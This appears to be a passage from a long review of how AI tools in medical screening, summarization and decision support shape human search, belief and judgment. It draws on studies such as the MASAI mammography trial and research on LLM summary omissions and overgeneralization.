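This search was more efficient on average. But the same eye movements would be a mistake if the cancer lay where the program had marked nothing, and an average over 150 cases can hide such cases.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI.

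The AI's silence may not explain all of this very large drop, because the unaided reading always came first and the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anybody in the second round. That would also explain why they recalled fewer healthy women whose mammograms carried false marks, with specificity on those cases rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which describes the later journal version, reports the researchers' conclusion that program makers should concentrate on avoiding misses, since readers may dismiss false marks themselves. That advice seems sensible, but we can't tell from ten readers and a set of cases full of AI errors how often the problem occurs in a clinic.

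The eye-tracking results in this study also suggest that narrower search is only part of the explanation. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, which seems too small a change to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when a mark was in the wrong place. The same laboratory has found this effect in some of its experiments but not in others.

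Simpler tasks make it easier to see when people stop looking. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), 47 untrained people did a search task with marks like those of a detection program. They looked at less of the display when marks were present, and missed more targets when a mark was on something other than the target.

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) then varied how reliable the marks were. The analysis covered 163 people who searched for a T among Ls on a background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle on every display with a T and on half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time in the reliable group and 25% in the unreliable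 group.

| | No circles | Unreliable circles | Reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found when the circle was on them | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found when the circle was elsewhere | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Time before correctly answering "absent" with a circle on the display | 4.4 s (no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

Reliable circles helped overall, but they also made people stop searching earlier and miss more of the targets outside the circle. Unreliable circles had neither effect. People in the reliable group were also quicker to answer "absent" on displays with no circle, so they seem to have searched less in general, not only when a circle appeared.

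Stopping early was partly reasonable, because people had less reason to keep looking when the circles were reliable. The proportions in the design imply that when the circle was on the wrong letter, there was a T elsewhere on 20% of displays in the reliable group and 43% in the unreliable group. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all the displays with a circle.) Stopping early can still be dangerous if missing a target is far worse than searching for a few more seconds, as it is in medicine.

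An alert labelled "sepsis" might have a similar effect on the ward. The nurse goes to the right patient but, after finding cloudy urine in the catheter, may not check the dressing over the patient's new hip. Radiologists have long known a version of this effect without AI, which they call "satisfaction of search". According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, detecting one target in an image can lead people to miss another. However, searching a patient, a record and a bedside is a much less constrained task than searching one image, so the size of the effect in these experiments can't be used to estimate its size on a ward.

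### 10,000 cases and 585 alerts

How people respond to alerts also depends on how often the alerts are right, and even a good program's alerts can be wrong most of the time. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are true targets. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 90 of the targets and 495 of the 9,900 other cases, so only about 15% of its alerts are right.

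| | Target present | No target | Total | Share with a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15.4% |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.11% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

The program flags only 5% of healthy cases, but there are 99 healthy cases for every target, so only about one alert in six and a half is real. If alerts arrive in random order, the chance that the next ten will all be false is nearly one in five.

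A nurse might easily start to neglect alerts after a few nights of this. The clinicians who told Zhang and colleagues that their sepsis module was useless may have had a similar experience. If the staff ignored a quarter of the alerts at random, they would miss 22 or 23 of the true ones, more than twice as many as the AI misses.

The evidence that false alerts lead to neglect is less direct than the arithmetic. In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, people took 2.4 seconds to find a target inside an unreliable circle and 1.5 seconds to find one inside a reliable circle, so unreliable marks lost some of their influence but not all. In the study by Taib and colleagues, mammogram readers recalled 61% of the healthy women whose mammograms carried false marks, compared with 79% of the same women when they read without AI. This drop in false recalls would be a good result if the readers had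 kept their sensitivity. Neither experiment involved hours of interruptions during other work, so a tired nurse may respond quite differently.

The AI leaves few targets among the 9,415 cases without an alert, about one in 940. A nurse finds a target for every six or seven flagged patients she checks, so it is natural for her to spend her time on them. If she does check the others, she may well search them badly, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people search for less time and require more evidence before reporting one.

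This neglect is hard for the program's users to detect. A reviewer would need to check about 2,400 randomly chosen unflagged cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses. A nurse could therefore work with this program for months and honestly report that it had never missed anything.

An AI program can still be worth using even if it leads staff to neglect the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose the staff would have found 71% of the AI's ten misses without it but find only 39% with it, as in the mammogram study. They would then miss about three patients whom they would otherwise have caught. They would still find more patients overall if, among the other 90, the AI's alerts led them to more than three whom they would otherwise have missed.

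Adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of neglect but increases the other. To use invented numbers again, a stricter threshold might reduce the false-alarm rate to 1% and the sensitivity to 70%. There would be only 169 alerts, and 41% of them would be real, so staff would have good reason to take them seriously. But the program would miss 30 targets instead of ten, and Moher and colleagues' results suggest that people search least carefully for missed targets when the program is usually right. A hospital that judges a threshold only by how well staff respond to alerts will overlook this effect.

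### The MASAI trial

Tests like these deliberately include many cases where the AI is wrong, so they can't show whether AI does more good than harm in ordinary use. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial comes closer to showing this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as the first randomised trial to introduce AI into a mammography screening programme.

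Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

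AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the difference in detection was smaller (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000) and just missed statistical significance. In that analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

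If workload means the number of readings, a 44% reduction implies that only about one examination in eight had a second reader. For the other seven, a low AI score replaced the second radiologist. This makes the trial a demanding test of what happens when the AI flags nothing, since only one radiologist could catch a cancer that it scored as low risk.

The most recent results concern interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the study's goal of showing that AI was not worse by more than 20%, though the upper end of the interval came close to that limit.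 The study did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but the news site ecancer reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following".

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or roughly one fewer for every seven extra cancers found at screening. The other six had no counterpart in the control group by the end of the follow-up, and they raise the measured sensitivity whether or not finding them helps the patient. Some would presumably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would only have led to unnecessary treatment.

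The position paper favours the hopeful interpretation, that the extra cancers were dangerous ones detected early, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm could look the same. Longer follow-up would help to show which interpretation is right.

Even so, the trial detected no increase in interval cancers in the group where most women no longer had a second reader. This is reassuring about the worst case, because we would expect an increase if cancers missed by the AI were common and its failure to flag them made radiologists nearly half as likely to catch them.

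### Sorting cases and marking images

MASAI introduced sorting and marking together, so we cannot tell from its results which of them mattered. Sorting determined how many radiologists read each examination, and marking directed their attention within the image. The reduction in work must have come mainly from sorting, because marks do not reduce the number of readers. The extra cancers detected are harder to explain. The marks may have pointed radiologists to lesions they would have overlooked, or radiologists who knew that an examination had a high score may have searched all of it more carefully, with or without marks.

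The eye-tracking studies isolate the effect of the AI's marks, because every reader read every case and nobody sorted the cases. They suggest that marks alone can improve readers' performance on average but may harm it on the cancers the AI misses.

The best comparison for sorting is the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which *AI software as a third reader* also describes. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing any AI output. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, radiologists discussed the case at a meeting, even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than two readers alone. Because the AI doesn't affect how the readers search, they get neither the benefit nor the harm of AI marks, but both still have to read every mammogram.

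Sorting could also change how people search by changing how common cancer is in the cases they read. Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, doubted that the change would be large. In remarks published by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), he noted that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half the cases would raise the figure only to 0.8% in the rest. He was curious whether radiologists would still behave as if cancer had become much more common. In MASAI, sorting concentrated cancers in the high-risk group more than in Wolfe's example, and the cases left to a single reader must have contained a smaller proportion of cancers than usual.

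A trial could separate the effects of sorting and marks by comparing four groups: sorting only, marks only, both and neither. It would need to be very large to detect differences in interval cancers, but could compare detection rates with fewer women.

### Marks before or after a person's own search

If marks narrow the search, an obvious remedy is to let people search before showing them the marks. Kunar says US regulators required this order for computer-aided detection, the older kind of marking program, and she tested it on students with no radiology training.

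In each condition, twenty students looked at 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancer that the researchers copied into the image. Of these 100, 60 had a mark around the cancer, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the healthy images also had marks. The students either saw the marks from the start or answered once before seeing them and again afterwards.

Students missed 29% of cancers when they saw the marks from the start and 21% when they searched first. False alarms did not differ significantly. Searching first helped most when the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was right, searching first led them to miss slightly more cancers, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because students who had already answered "no cancer" were reluctant to change their minds. When there was no mark, the order made no significant difference.

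The best order depends on how often the AI is right and how it fails, so Kunar goes too far in recommending searching before seeing the AI's marks as the default for all clinical settings. In her experiment, the marks located only 60% of the cancers. Another AI might mark 90 of 100 targets and miss ten. If delaying its marks causes people to miss another 5% of the 90, they lose four or five targets, and Kunar's results give no clear reason to expect them to find more of the ten unmarked ones in return. The students in her experiment also spent little more than a second on the first search and half a second on the second, unlike in a clinical reading.

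People who know help is coming may also search less carefully. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues tested this with non-experts in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019). Kunar reports that participants who expected marks looked at less of the image on the first search than those who expected none. Her own results suggest that this need not cancel out the benefit of searching first, but she did not include a group that never had marks, so her results can't show whether the first search suffered.

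Kunar also let students ask for the marks instead of showing them automatically. Students asked for them on only 34% of images, and were not significantly more likely to ask when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). People who have overlooked something have no particular reason to think they need help, which limits how much any optional tool can help them. Gommers's eye-tracking team is now comparing AI information that appears immediately with information shown on request, according to the radiology society RSNA.

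In at least one small experiment with practising radiologists, it made little difference whether they saw the AI's rating before or after giving their own, though the experiment concerned suggested diagnostic categories more than noticing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists went along with deliberately wrong AI ratings in 65 of 180 readings when they saw the AI's rating first. When they saw it after giving their own, they abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one in 61 of 180. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a radiologist who saw the AI's rating first might have made the same mistake without it. But they suggest that forming an opinion first is not enough to keep a wrong AI rating from changing it.

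On the ward, a doctor who is already reviewing the woman in bed 12 can examine her before opening the AI's list of suspicious findings. The alert has to reach the nurse before she gets to the bed, because its purpose is to get her there sooner. But a hospital could send an alert that says only "review bed 12 now" and show the word "sepsis" after the nurse has entered what she found. She would then have a reason to check the dressing as well as the catheter. Treatment would start later when sepsis was the right answer, and a hospital would have to measure that delay before adopting the idea.

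## Knowledge: how AI summaries and explanations shape what people believe

After the nurse reaches bed 12, the team still has to work out what is wrong with the patient. A doctor working without AI picks out the facts that matter, combines them into an explanation, judges how confident to be in it, and predicts what will happen next if it is right. AI output can replace part of the doctor's work at each step.

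| Step | What the doctor does without AI | What can replace it | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting facts | Reads notes, charts and results | A summary of the record | Facts she would have come across without looking for them |
| Joining them into an account | Compares possible explanations | The order and wording of the summary, which suggest one explanation | The other explanations |
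| Estimating confidence | Considers how strong the evidence is and what is missing | A score, or the tone of an answer | A sense of how thin the evidence is |
| Projecting what comes next | Works out what each explanation would lead to | A predicted risk or course of illness | The expectation that would have shown her she was wrong |

The steps affect one another. A doctor who suspects an infection looks for signs of it, and a program that writes a summary in response to a sepsis alert may similarly select facts that suggest infection.

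### A summary with no false sentence

Suppose the doctor reads this summary of the woman's record:

> Second day after hip replacement. Urinary catheter in place; urine cloudy. White cell count has risen from 11 to 16 since yesterday. Temperature 38.1°C, heart rate 118, blood pressure falling overnight.

Every sentence in the summary would pass a check against the record, but the summary omits the woman's haemoglobin, which has dropped from 108 to 84 grams per litre since yesterday. Some drop is common after a hip replacement, so the result doesn't prove she is bleeding, but it should make the doctor think bleeding is much more likely.

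Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It multiplies the odds before a piece of evidence by how much more often that evidence occurs under one explanation than under the other. Suppose the facts in the summary make sepsis nine times as likely as bleeding, and that haemoglobin falls this far in 80% of patients who are bleeding and 10% of patients with sepsis. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the possibility that she has both.)

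| What the doctor believes about the haemoglobin | Odds of sepsis against bleeding | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she hasn't thought about it | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| It is steady, because the summary doesn't mention it | 9 × 90/20 = 40.5 to 1 | 98% |
| It has fallen | 9 × 10/80 = 1.1 to 1 | 53% |

An omission from an AI summary can lead the reader to a false belief. If the summary includes only one blood result, the doctor may reasonably assume that the others were unremarkable. She then believes the patient's haemoglobin is steady and counts this as evidence against bleeding, when it has actually fallen.

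Her reasoning is sound. Given only the facts in the summary, 90% is the right answer, and reading the summary more carefully would not change it.

The mistake also affects what the doctor expects to happen next. If the woman has sepsis, fluids and antibiotics should raise her blood pressure. Fluids would also raise it for a while if she were bleeding, so an improvement in the first half hour might seem to confirm the diagnosis. A doctor who knew about the haemoglobin result would have planned to repeat the test and would have called the surgeon early.

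Giving everyone the same summary does not solve the problem. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) stresses the value of shared situation awareness, the degree to which team members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. If the nurse, the doctor and the surgeon all read this summary, they may well agree, but none of them will know about the haemoglobin.

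### What AI answers leave out

A reviewer can check a summary for false statements by comparing it with the record, but checking for omissions also requires a list of what the summary should contain. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, used such lists to test five language models on 100 everyday scenarios. Each list had two or three critical items, meaning information that would change the user's decision or protect them. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to run a generator, which can fill a house with carbon monoxide.

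The models answered each question with and without a stored note that the user prefers short, simple answers. Without the note, between 4% and 16% of answers missed at least one critical item, depending on the model. With the note, the rate rose for all five models, to between 12% and 64%. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. But short answers can still be complete. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model with the largest increase, kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer to the generator question.

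This result should worry hospitals, because doctors have good reasons to want short summaries, but it doesn't show how often clinical summaries omit something critical. One language model wrote the scenarios, another checked them and a single person reviewed them. Two other models judged the answers and agreed on 82% of the critical items. No people read the answers, so we don't know how many would have made a worse decision because of them. A doctor might also notice that a summary leaves out haemoglobin, whereas someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning can't notice that a warning about it is missing.

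### Claims that become broader

A summary can also keep a finding but drop the conditions under which it holds. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. One abstract reported that, among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin. One model's summary was that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after hip or knee replacement. A doctor could not tell from the summary's conclusion that the trial did not include patients who had a hip replaced because of a fracture.

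Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. They tried several prompts, including one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many texts out of 100 had a broad conclusion.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 | – |
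| Summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Summaries by DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Summaries by ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader, with the exception of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. None of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the originals overall, although 39 of 100 summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a broad conclusion when the prompt told it to work step by step. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI and expert summaries of the same full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio does not directly compare probabilities. If 30% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries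 did, a little over twice the share.

The counts may also overstate the danger, because a change of tense was enough for a summary to count as broader. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense under every prompt. "The drug reduced strokes" and "the drug reduces strokes" differ in scope, but few doctors would treat a patient differently after reading one instead of the other. Omitting the words "because of osteoarthritis" is a more serious change. Changes from a quantified claim to an unquantified one were also common, and GPT-4 Turbo made them in 51 of 200 summaries when given the plain request.

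How much such wording misleads depends on the reader. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret unquantified claims differently, and suggests that the models take them more broadly than researchers may intend. A model's interpretation also depends on which part of a document it receives. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually rated a study's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, at least in some fields. Similarly, a clinician might explain in a hospital record that a urinary infection is possible but end with the heading "urinary infection", and a program that gives most weight to headings would miss the uncertainty.

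### The confidence gap

The doctor also has to judge how far to trust what she reads. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so researchers can measure how probable it made its chosen answer compared with the alternatives. This measure is useful for judging how far to trust the answer, but readers seldom see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) calls it model confidence and compares it with how confident people are in the answer after reading the model's words.

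In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with an AI answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, while a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers used two measures:

- **Calibration** is how well confidence matches accuracy on average. If someone is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 should be right.
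- **Discrimination** is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

People were less well calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions they overestimated how often the AI was right. They could hardly tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with discrimination of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for model confidence. The model's own probabilities therefore contained much of the information people needed.

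Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, and people had no way of knowing that the set was unusually hard for it. But this can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because expecting too much of every answer does not change which answers someone trusts more.

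A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should have been. But they were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

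One remedy is to match the wording to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two matched, and both calibration and discrimination improved. However, people's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They had little knowledge of their own to use when they doubted the AI. Across the exam experiments, when people changed the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. A doctor who learns that the AI is unsure can order another blood test, so matching the wording to the model's confidence might help more in a hospital than it did in these experiments.

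Even so, model confidence has limits. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers, leaving the user with fewer than 40 answers out of 100. Model confidence also cannot account for a document that the model never received. A model could give sepsis a high probability from an incomplete record, and the missing haemoglobin result or allergy letter would not lower its confidence.

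### Why a fluent explanation convinces people

A colleague's good explanation of a diagnosis is some evidence that she is right, because people usually struggle to explain what they don't understand. A good explanation from a language model is much weaker evidence, because models can write one for almost anything. In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers asked the model to explain each answer after it had chosen it, so its wrong answers came with explanations too.

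Suppose a model writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By the same rule as before, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 95/90, or about 1.06. Someone who was 75% confident beforehand should now be 76% confident. If she is 95% confident after reading it, nearly all of the increase is unjustified.

The explanation may also make the reader feel that she understands the case. An account of why this is sepsis mentions the fever, the urine and the white cells, and each fact makes sense. But understanding the case also means knowing which facts would point to bleeding instead, and an explanation of one diagnosis gives her no practice at comparing two. (Explanations attached to a recommendation raise the further question of whether people accept it, which belongs to the decision stage.)

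Feeling engaged is not a reliable sign of learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on the test than a control group that used traditional study methods.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers could not reliably distinguish research abstracts written by people from abstracts that a language model had written or edited. Among readers who knew how each abstract was produced, 55% preferred the AI-edited version, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference. Knowing the source seems to have affected preferences more than the prose did. These preferences don't show which version readers understood best.

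### Depth of learning

A doctor who reads a patient's record herself has to decide what is relevant, notice when two notes disagree and work out what connects them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested whether people learn less when AI does this kind of work. They compared people who learned about a topic from a language model with people who used web search. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

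People who learned from an AI's synthesis developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the format, because a synthesis spares people the work of finding and combining sources, which would have taught them more. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) adds that including web links with the AI's answer did not restore the depth. This counts against relying on links to the underlying documents, such as those in the University of Pennsylvania's record assistant, to keep doctors reading the record.

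Besides reporting on their own learning, participants wrote advice about their topic, which 1,501 other people rated without knowing how the writers had learned. The raters found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025). The page also reports the researchers' view that language models may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things. If so, projection could suffer most, since predicting how a patient will respond to fluids requires knowing how the body works as well as what the record contains.

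These results may not apply to doctors. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the researchers paid participants regardless of the quality of their advice. A doctor who is responsible for the patient has much more reason to read further. She also has much less time, and a quick summary may be better than reading the record for the two minutes she has. Depth hardly matters for a simple factual question, such as when the catheter went in.

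### Conversations and dashboards

People can get the same data as answers to their questions or as charts on a screen. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats in a study of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. About half asked questions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest used a dashboard with filters and charts. Both tools used the same simulated factory data. Everyone did three tasks, each requiring more pieces of information than the one before.

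The chatbot reduced mental workload overall compared with the dashboard, and people finished the easier tasks faster with it. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions, and people did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. The researchers had expected the dashboard to be especially hard for people less skilled with data, but found no reliable sign of this.

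Complexity may not be the only reason the chatbot's advantage shrank. Everybody did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users had also had more practice by the time they reached the hardest one. Figliè and colleagues had a good reason to fix the order, since the later tasks built on the earlier ones, but their experiment can't separate the effects of complexity and practice.

Their explanation is still plausible. To compare several measurements in a conversation, a person has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, while a dashboard keeps all the measurements in view. A doctor on the ward who asks whether the woman has signs of infection may also get a correct answer that doesn't mention haemoglobin, because the doctor didn't ask about it. If the doctor's screen charts the woman's pulse, blood pressure, white cells and haemoglobin over the past two days, she might notice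 the falling haemoglobin without having thought of bleeding. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two formats, and a hospital could do so by showing such a chart next to every AI summary.

### Writing with AI suggestions

People form beliefs while writing as well as reading. A doctor who types "Impression:" in her notes may get the AI suggestion "sepsis, likely urinary source" and accept it because accepting is quick and the suggestion sounds reasonable.

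Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied whether biased autocomplete suggestions can change what people think. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes they expressed had moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract of the 2026 paper, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions among the issues.

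Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced how much biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's opinions. This surprised the team because both have helped against misinformation. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people write the biased view themselves and then come to hold it.

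We should be careful about applying this to a diagnosis. The researchers made the suggestions biased on purpose, and nothing in an opinion about the death penalty corresponds to a blood result that could prove the writer wrong. A survey straight after writing also can't show how long the change lasts. But the result does suggest that telling doctors to be careful with AI-drafted notes may not be enough. A hospital could instead leave the impression blank until the doctor has written it, and let the AI draft the rest. (An AI-drafted note can go on to influence later summaries, which is part of how errors spread over time.)

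### Misjudging one's own performance

People who use AI also need to know how well they are doing with it, or they won't know when to slow down and check. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) let 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than people without AI but overestimated their scores by about four points, according to a WBUR column (2026).

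For example, suppose someone would have scored 10 on a test alone, but with AI she scores 13 and thinks she scored 17. If she knew she would have scored 10 alone, she would think the AI added seven points when it added three. AI probably didn't cause all of her four-point overestimate, since people often overestimate themselves on tests without it.

HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which researchers promised about 500 people extra money for judging their own performance accurately, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the overestimates. A student who works through a logic problem alone usually knows when she has guessed. Most participants, however, rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and many just copied the question in, so they saw few contradictions or failed attempts that could have told them which answers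 were doubtful.

Doctors may face the same difficulty. A doctor who works through a patient's record under time pressure knows that she skipped the last three letters. A summary saves her that work, but she no longer knows what she has missed and may feel that she has covered the whole record.

### When AI improves understanding

AI can also help people learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined randomised trials with students. In 12 trials with 955 participants, those who used a language model as a personalised learning aid scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). This effect would move an average student to about the 70th percentile of the control group.

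The result is much less certain than that interval suggests. The trials differed so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* describes four other meta-analyses from 2025, which also found generally positive effects, with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. One of them found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy.

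These findings are compatible with Melumad and Yun's. The trials compared learning with an AI aid against learning without one, while Melumad and Yun compared AI answers with web search, which requires people to find and combine the sources themselves. A learning aid can also set questions and correct mistakes, so the student still does much of the thinking. A summary on a ward is meant to save the doctor work. It would support her understanding better if it also listed the other diagnoses that fit the facts and the results that would distinguish them, which would give her a reason to look up the haemoglobin.

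A hospital could test this with simulated patients. One group of doctors would read the record, another would read an ordinary AI summary, and a third would read a summary that listed alternative diagnoses. Some summaries would omit a critical fact. Each doctor would then give a diagnosis and say how sure they were, what they expected in the next hour, and which result would change their mind. Their answers would show whether they had missed the fact, given too little weight to another diagnosis, or been too confident, even when they happened to choose the right treatment.

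## Decision: how people weigh an AI recommendation

The doctor at bed 12 thinks the woman probably has sepsis, and the AI recommends blood cultures, fluids and an antibiotic from the penicillin family. The doctor can accept this plan, change it or reject it. If the AI is right more often than the doctor, it makes sense for her to give its advice some weight. But a recommendation can also change her choice for reasons that have little to do with how good the advice is.

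### How a recommendation changes a choice

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. Suppose the doctor would have given 500 ml of fluid on her own, but gives 900 ml after the AI suggests 1,000 ml. This doesn't prove that she anchored, because the suggestion is evidence and may justify the change. A better test is to vary whether she sees the suggestion before or after forming her own view. It should count equally either way, so if it influences her more when it comes first, she is probably anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites an experiment in which people decided better when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision.

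A recommendation can also narrow the options people consider. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested four replacements. When it misidentified that ingredient, all four suggestions replaced the wrong one, so participants could compare them carefully and still choose badly. The doctor would be in the same position if she compared two antibiotics for a patient who was bleeding.

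People sometimes adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish this from offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keeps reasoning about the rest. The doctor is offloading if she chooses a drug herself and asks the AI for the correct dose, but surrendering if she prescribes a drug simply because the AI recommended it.

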